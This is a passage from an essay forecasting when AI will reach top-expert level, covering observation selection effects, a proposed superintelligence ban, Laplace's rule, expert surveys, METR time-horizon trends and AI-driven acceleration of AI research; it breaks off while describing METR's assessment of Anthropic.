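The other way is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not very hard. This also requires assuming that engineers will soon solve problems that are not very hard, and evolution is no evidence for that. Like the emulation argument, this argument supports the possibility of AI much better than it supports any prediction of when it will arrive.

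### Why our own existence is weak evidence

It also matters whether intelligence evolved easily or by a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it develops on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under either hypothesis, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where such intelligence developed. This is called an observation selection effect.

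By Bayes's rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if intelligence is easy ÷ chance of the evidence if it is hard).

Philosophers disagree about what chances to put in the brackets. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who exist. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved, so both chances are 1 and the odds do not change. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. The odds then shift by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ towards easy intelligence, and hardly any discovery in biology could shift them back. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a factual question almost without looking at the facts.

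Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people judging how easily intelligence evolves have to look for evidence that their own existence did not guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. The step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals therefore can't have been a fluke, unless all these animals inherited some lucky feature from that ancestor. None of them reached human level, so the step to human intelligence could still have been hard.

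The timing of evolution also gives some information. The physicist Brandon Carter supposed that intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Among planets where all n steps do happen within a habitable period T, the share on which they have happened by time t is about

(t/T)ⁿ.

If life on Earth has used 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years available to it, seven hard steps would put Earth among the earliest 21 per cent of planets that complete them, which is unremarkable. With a hundred steps, only about one such planet in five billion would be so early. The model therefore allows a few extremely improbable steps but not a long series of them. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years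 ago.

There may have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took a long time to become suitable for them and for some of their forerunners. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

Today's AI is better evidence than any of this. The selection effect doesn't apply to it directly, because people would have existed whether or not training a neural network could produce a system that solves a famous problem in mathematics. If workable designs for intelligence were one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ flukes, it would be very surprising that engineers had come this far. A sceptic can reasonably object that the models learned from human writing and so benefited from some of evolution's luck. That matters for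 how hard it would be to create intelligence from nothing, but engineers already have human writing to work with.

### Catastrophe, shortage and loss of interest

Even if top-expert-level AI is possible, something could still stop people from building it. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and divides them into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages, and a lack of will, which includes both loss of interest and deliberate prevention. He thinks a lack of will is more likely. But a defeater would have to last for centuries to make a forecast of "within centuries" wrong, because one that lasted thirty years would only delay the result.

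A catastrophe such as a nuclear war would end AI research for good if it killed everyone. A collapse that left survivors might also prevent AI from matching the smartest humans within centuries, because it took about 235 years to get from the first practical steam engine, in 1712, to the transistor, in 1947. Survivors would have books and scrap metal to speed them up, but the most easily extracted coal and oil would be gone.

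A shortage of compute or data seems less likely to last. Chalmers points out that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. AI companies may well run short of chips, electricity or good text. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person learns a language from a few hundred million words at most, while developers train leading models on trillions. So methods that need far less electricity and data must be possible, and a shortage would give researchers a strong reason to look for them.

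Loss of interest is the least likely of the four defeaters. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s but recovered both times, even though AI had far fewer commercial uses then. AI now does valuable work, so loss of interest would stop progress only if every company and government able to develop it further stayed uninterested for generations.

### Prohibition

Support for banning such AI has grown. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI development. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies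 endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The article also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a temporary pause and a permanent ban. The pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The ban would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

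The bill's definition of "superintelligence" includes AI much weaker than a system far beyond the best humans. A system that only matched people across many fields would be illegal, so the ban would certainly cover AI at the level of top experts. A court might even decide that the best models of 2026 already meet the bill's standard of "a broad range." If every country adopted and enforced such a law, the forecast would not come true while the law was in force. The pause matters much less to the forecast because it would end once the agency was ready.

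### What it would take for a ban to last

Suppose that a worldwide ban has the same chance q of failing every year. The chance that it lasts T years is then

(1 − q)ᵀ.

A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300. For an even chance of lasting 300 years, its yearly chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 430. If any of ten countries could break it independently, each country's yearly chance of doing so would have to be about 1 in 4,300. In practice, the yearly risk would change over time. It might fall if breaking the ban became taboo, as slavery has in most places, or rise if breaking it became easier.

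A ban on such AI would probably become easier to break over time. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, a project that needs $10 billion of hardware today would need about $10,000 of it in 40 years. Better training methods would lower the cost further. Inspectors who can watch a few dozen enormous data centres could not watch every office with $10,000 to spend. A ban meant to last for centuries would therefore have to restrict the production of advanced chips, and probably some research, as well as the finished systems.

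Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging comparison for a ban on AI. Sanders and Casar liken their proposed prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The treaty against the spread of these weapons has been in force since 1970, and most countries have kept to it. But five countries had openly tested a bomb by then and nine have one now, even though bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are much harder to make than software is to copy. Four new nuclear states in half a century is a fairly good record for limiting the spread of weapons, but it would be a failure for a ban on AI because a single successful project could defeat the ban.

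Rivalry between countries makes such a project more likely. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. Japan faced similar pressure over ships. In 1635 its military government forbade the country's lords to build large ships. The ban lasted until 1853, when the government repealed it within months of the arrival of American steam warships. A determined state can hold back a technology at home for a long time, but not if rivals keep developing it. Sanders and Casar therefore want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world.

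Lasting enforcement would probably require an authority that could inspect chip factories and large computing sites in every country and survive wars and changes of government. No existing institution comes close to meeting these requirements. Chalmers mentions that machines more intelligent than any human might instead prevent the creation of still better ones. That could stop superintelligence, but it would come too late to prevent AI that matches top experts.

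## Forecasts from base rates and expert surveys

We can know that top-expert-level AI is possible without knowing when anyone will build it. The simplest way to estimate the date is to count the years in which people have tried and failed, ignoring how AI works. Researchers and professional forecasters have much more information than this, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and many past predictions were wrong by decades.

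### Counting the years without success

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a run of trials. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

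(s + 1) / (n + 2).

AI became a field of research in 1956, with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then is a trial, there had been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72. The chance of a 71st failure is 71/72, the chance of another after that is 72/73, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for N years, nearly everything cancels and leaves 71/(N + 71). The chance of success within N years is therefore

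N / (N + 71).

This gives a probability of 58 per cent within the next 100 years and 81 per cent within the next 300. The probability reaches 50 per cent after 71 years, in 2097, because under Laplace's rule a wait always has about an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Counting in months or decades instead of years changes the 100-year figure only slightly, to 59 or 56 per cent respectively.

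The start date makes a large difference. Charles Babbage described a programmable mechanical computer in 1837, and counting from then lowers the figure for 300 years to 61 per cent. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition, raises it to 95 per cent. The year 1956 is a sensible compromise. Hardly anyone tried to build a thinking machine in the century after Babbage, so those years are weak evidence that it is difficult, while counting from 2012 ignores half a century of real attempts.

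The starting assumption about the chance of success matters even more. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of success on the first one. Applied in 1956, it would have given the new field an even chance of finishing the job within a year. Tom Davidson objected to this in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He replaced the 1 in 2 with a first-year chance of 1 in m, which changes the formula to

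N / (N + m + 69).

To choose m, Davidson looked at how often research fields achieve very ambitious goals, how often inventions transform society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as reasonable alternatives.

| Start date and first-year chance | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
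| 1837, 1 in 2 | 34% | 61% |
| 1956, 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 58% | 81% |
| 2012, 1 in 2 | 87% | 95% |
| 1956, 1 in 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1956, 1 in 300 (Davidson's choice) | 21% | 45% |
| 1956, 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 22% |

Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research or computing instead of by calendar time. Both had grown so fast that one recent year counted for as much as many early years, which raised the estimated chance of success soon. Combining these versions, he estimated that the chance of success was about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. These figures were a starting point and not his own forecast, because he had deliberately left out evidence about how close AI already was.

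Laplace's rule also makes the odd assumption that success is certain eventually. Suppose someone in 1956 had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI at this level was impossible, and had otherwise followed Laplace. The rule gives only a 1 in 71 chance of 70 yearly failures in a row, so by 2026 their estimate of the chance of impossibility would have risen to 89 per cent. With Davidson's starting chance of 1 in 300, 70 failures in a row have an 81 per cent chance, and the estimate rises only to 12 per cent. Seventy years without success is therefore strong evidence that AI at this level is impossible only for someone who expected it to come quickly.

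Base rates alone do not establish that AI is likely to match top experts within centuries. The more defensible starting assumptions give probabilities both above and below 50% for the next 300 years. But the formula counts 1966 and 2026 alike as years without success. A forecaster who also considers that AI has started to solve famous problems in mathematics should be able to make a better estimate.

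There is some evidence that forecasters beat Laplace's rule. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with the rule's. Metaculus did much better overall, by 1.25 points on Grilo's scale, but led by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Either AI is harder to forecast than most subjects or Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

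### What the surveys found

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

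Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at the AGI conferences, who were unusually committed to building such machines. This probably made the overall dates earlier, but only slightly for the more distant ones. The 29 highly cited authors who replied gave median dates of 2050 and 2070.

Respondents could also tick a box marked "never". Seven (4 per cent) ticked it for the 50 per cent date and 28 (16.5 per cent) for the 90 per cent date. Some of the 28 may have thought such machines quite likely but doubted that anyone could ever be 90 per cent sure of them.

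A machine as good as a typical human is well short of top-expert level, so Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it is that, within 30 years of such a machine existing, another will greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 75 per cent overall and 50 per cent among the highly cited authors. Someone who shared both median views of that more cautious group would have to give these superior machines at least a 45 per cent chance of existing by 2100 (90 per cent times 50 per cent).

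Opinion had been much more sceptical a few years earlier. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41 per cent of the 123 people who voted said never, and another 41 per cent said more than 50 years. "Every aspect" is a high bar, and some voters may have taken it to include emotion or consciousness.

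The AI Impacts surveys are far larger. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast gives a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance that they will be able to carry out every occupation by 2116.

Since the previous survey in 2022, the date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were almost identical, so new wording can't explain the change. The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys.

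In the LEAP panel's latest forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Here AGI means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all desk work. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80 per cent chance and a median date of 2047.

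It would be easy to misread this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The dates apply only to the 80 per cent of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chances are roughly

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%.

The even chance comes in the late 2050s. (The sums are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not be the person with the median answer to the other.)

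LEAP's 80 per cent is in one way a stronger figure than the AI Impacts dates. Unlike the AI Impacts question about tasks, LEAP's question, as the institute describes it, does not ask people to assume that science continues undisturbed. A panellist who expected a world war or a lasting ban should therefore already have lowered their answer, and multiplying the 80 per cent by a further chance of avoiding such events would count the same risks twice. The remaining 20 per cent also includes futures in which AGI arrives in 2110 or 2250, which would still fit a claim about centuries.

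Metaculus's users expect AI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2020 they forecast that a general AI system was about 50 years away. By October 2025 their forecast date was October 2033. During 2026 it moved to November 2030, with a 50 per cent chance that the true date falls between March 2028 and October 2036, and by December it was April 2030. The date has not always moved closer, and had slipped by about two years in the twelve months before February 2026.

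People who forecast on Metaculus for pleasure are probably more excited about AI than most, as 80,000 Hours notes. Thirty-three superforecasters answering the same question in a 2022 tournament gave only a 25 per cent chance by 2048. The groups' forecasts are closer over the longer run. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 81 per cent in January 2023. The LEAP experts gave almost the same figure three years later, although Samotsvety expected AGI much earlier in the century.

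### Why wording and arithmetic move the dates

The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations is one sign that respondents were improvising, and their answers to two forms of the same question are another. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which a milestone would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The two forms should produce the same answers on average.

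Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw responses from 2023 and found that forecasts differed with how the question was asked. Respondents asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task gave a median of 20 years. The same kind of respondents, given the same definition but asked for probabilities instead, gave a median of 30 per cent at 20 years and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years.

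One likely reason is that asking people for the year in which the chance reaches 90 per cent suggests that there is such a year, and most people will name one. They are free to answer zero when asked for the chance within ten years.

Alexander's broader explanation is that most respondents had no settled view. He compares the survey to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Respondents knew the two words meant the same people, but they were making up an opinion on the spot, and a friendlier word was enough to change some answers. Many AI researchers spend their careers on subjects such as robot arms or image recognition and may never have thought about when machines will do everything. Alexander found the same problem in the 2016 survey, where the median date was 2061 when the question was about tasks and 2138 when it was about occupations.

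The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers, most of all for forecasts about centuries. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Using this method, Adamczewski calculated that the chance of automating every task reaches 80 per cent in 2110, but the chance of automating every occupation doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843. The second date appears to contradict any claim that human-level AI is very likely within 300 years.

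But hardly anyone expects a date like 2843. If seven out of ten researchers are certain that machines will do every job by 2150, and the other three are certain that they won't for thousands of years, the average probability is 70 per cent in 2150 and still 70 per cent in 2800. The real responses are less extreme but similarly divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near 100 per cent. For 2500, most respondents thought full automation nearly certain, but a sizeable minority did not.

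Adamczewski's preferred alternative takes the median respondent's probability for each year and combines the questions about tasks and occupations. This gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. The median almost completely hides the views of the sceptical minority, while the average lets those views lower the whole curve. His measure of disagreement may be the most informative figure. For 2103, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 25 to 100 per cent.

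Any single year from these surveys is a poor basis for planning, because the wording of the question can move it by decades even when the definition stays the same.

### Forecasts that were too early

Some of the founders of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 61 years later they still can't. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 dates from the same period.

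These predictions may not be typical of what researchers thought, since people remember them partly for their boldness. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom report that the most common answer was more than 50 years, followed by 50 years. No such machine existed by 2022, so the largest group was right.

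A popular joke about AI is that it is always 30 years away. Alexander calls this Platt's Law, after the writer Charles Platt, and suggests that the number is attractive because 30 years is soon enough to interest an audience but long enough that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check.

If forecasters followed Platt's Law, their predicted dates would slip by one year every year. Alexander tested this by comparing the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, which asked about the same 32 milestones, such as writing a history essay or beating people at the video game Angry Birds. The typical predicted date slipped by three years, half of the six expected under Platt's Law. The predicted date for machines that can do every task moved earlier instead, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Platt's Law may explain some of the answers, but it can't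 explain why that date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys.

### Forecasts that were too late

Since about 2022, forecasts have usually underestimated AI progress. Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey that AI had already reached when he wrote, all before the median forecast date. The surveyed researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. They even predicted that AI would take five years to win at poker, although a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

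The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. The milestone they expected first, Angry Birds, was still unmet.

The 2016 survey had looked much better when Alexander graded it in 2023, with six milestones early and six late. Some of its longer forecasts have since gone badly wrong. The researchers surveyed expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and AI is doing so forty years early. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could in 2023.

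Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked at forecasts from the past 18 months, many of them his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming he forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

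Almost no one predicted how soon AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. Todd reports that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and that their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize type was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, some 28 years sooner. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had said about 2050, so the estimate had moved further from the actual date less than two years before the problem was solved. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

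AI had nearly reached the LEAP panel's end-of-2026 forecast for software tasks by early May. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate in 2028, experts in 2030 and members of the public in 2037.

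Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also tended to expect a test score of 10 per cent to rise next to 12, although when AI is improving at a steady rate, a rise from 10 to 20 is as big a step as a rise from 2 to 4.

Not every forecast about AI has been too slow. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

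The worst underestimates were also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Tests of that kind are easy to forecast and score, so they make up most of the record. There are far fewer scored forecasts of abilities like research judgement and taste, which top-expert-level AI also needs. Concluding from FrontierMath that AGI will also arrive three years earlier than forecast assumes that all these abilities advance together, which they haven't so far.

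Sarma and colleagues warn that too few forecasts about AGI have reached their target dates for anyone to know how well calibrated they are, meaning whether, for example, predictions given an 80 per cent chance come true about 80 per cent of the time. They also think the shift towards earlier dates means more because surveys, prediction platforms and models of computing growth all show it. I would discount that agreement somewhat, because the people behind all three use the same chatbots and read the same news, so a single impressive product can move every forecast at once.

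### What errors of this size mean for centuries

An error of thirty or forty years that would ruin a forecast for 2040 makes little difference to one for 2326. If AI takes about four times as long as the LEAP experts expect, the same error Simon and Newell made about chess, their 80 per cent chance within 74 years becomes an 80 per cent chance within 296 years, which is still "within centuries". If AI instead progresses faster than they expect, as it has for most forecasters lately, the claim is even more likely to be true.

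Even the latest of the AI Impacts dates gives the claim some support. The average forecast for automating every occupation, including manual work, passes 50 per cent probability in 2116, more than 200 years before the 300-year period ends.

The forecasting record is less useful for judging whether the goal can be reached at all. Early predictions such as Simon's would have missed their deadlines whether the goal was slow to reach or impossible. AI's progress since then makes impossibility much less believable for most kinds of cognitive work, but some ability that top experts have could still prove out of reach. The sceptical minority in the AI Impacts surveys may have such an ability in mind, or may be giving careless answers to a question about the far future.

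Taking the LEAP figure as the best single guide, I would put the chance of top-expert-level AI within 300 years at 80 per cent or a little higher. LEAP's definition is somewhat less demanding than top-expert level, which is a reason to go lower. But its deadline is 2100, and the extra 226 years should more than make up for the difference unless there is a permanent barrier between very good professionals and the best, which Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not expect.

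## Forecasts from the pace of AI research

Forecasters can also measure how good AI is at some kind of work and extrapolate from how quickly it improves. Unlike surveys, which record what people believe about AI, this method measures AI itself. It also uses more evidence than the base-rate formula, which counts years and ignores how AI works. But it works only if the trend continues and the measurement is close to the ability that matters. In late 2026 forecasters disagree about whether either condition holds. Some think AI is already speeding up its own development so much that it could match top experts before 2028.

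### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated success rate, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

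p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 per cent when t equals h, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The chance is 80 per cent when (t/h)ᵇ equals 1/4. With b = 1, for example, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours.

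A horizon describes how hard tasks are by how long they take people. An agent usually works through them several times faster. A 50 per cent horizon is an average, so the agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

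METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measures models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The 50 per cent horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. The doubling time for the best models' horizon is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

### From three hours to a working year

In spring 2026 METR measured an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings still to go was

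log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3.

If each doubling takes four months, close to the rate since 2023, these doublings would take 37 months and end in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, METR's original figure, they would take 65 months and end in late 2031. At the 89-day rate, they would end in August 2028.

A more recent starting point brings the dates forward. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), a critic of such extrapolations, discusses an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. He explains that this figure is converted from general benchmark scores, so it is less reliable than a direct measurement. From 26.7 hours, 6.2 doublings remain, which would take until October 2028 at four months each or spring 2030 at seven.

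Errors in the measured horizons don't change these dates much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by five to eight months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

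The rate of growth is the bigger uncertainty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reports that a tenfold increase in task length does not always raise the difficulty for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. The best models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 probably make the later, harder progress look faster than it was.

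The recent speed may also be partly due to a single improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies can introduce that method only once, so they would need other improvements of similar size to keep up the pace.

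Long tasks are also hard to time, and nobody has a good way to time one that takes a year. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

### Why a long horizon is not general ability

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks might not be able to do a year of an employee's work. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Each is self-contained, so the human times are those of a new hire or a freelancer with no background in the project. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and vague goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also found that horizons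 in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

In November 2026 METR tried to measure some of what its earlier tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. ("R&D" is research and development.) Some of the new tasks need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

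In early 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50 per cent horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. OpenAI and Google have since published data on how their own staff use AI, and the tasks it reliably completes for them are far shorter.

Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the 26.7-hour estimate is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios are still 33 and 41. He concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart are badly misleading.

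That conclusion treats the two kinds of task as comparable, but they differ in ways that exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach an 80 per cent success rate at any task length. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, 12 minutes is a useful pessimistic starting point. Growing from 12 minutes to a working year takes 13.3 doublings, which would finish in early 2031 if each took four months and in mid-2034 if each took seven. Naam thinks in-house horizons are growing more slowly than that. If each doubling took two years, the date would be 2053.

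### How AI could speed up AI research

All these dates assume a steady rate of progress. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, in which progress would speed up once machines could design better machines, but a milder speedup could happen earlier. If AI helps its developers work faster, the next model will arrive sooner and may help them more. Progress will keep accelerating this way only if the researchers' speed grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement requires.

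Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help it would take to double the speed of progress. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. Write c for the growth rate that comes from compute and m for the rate that comes from methods, so that total progress is c + m. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total means raising m by a factor x such that

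c + xm = 2(c + m).

If the two sources used to contribute equally, x is 3. If methods contributed twice as much as compute, x is 2.5.

But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments also need compute. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labour × compute for experiments).

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. Making researchers ten times as fast helps more than hiring ten times as many, because larger teams duplicate work and get in one another's way. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls this increase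 in researchers' speed serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that at an acceleration of 4, AI would be as useful to a company as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

The square root is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. If experiments matter more than labour, compute would be the bottleneck, and even a very large speed-up in labour would do little for progress.

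### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether the loop has started comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR published the results on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems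 or its unreleased models.

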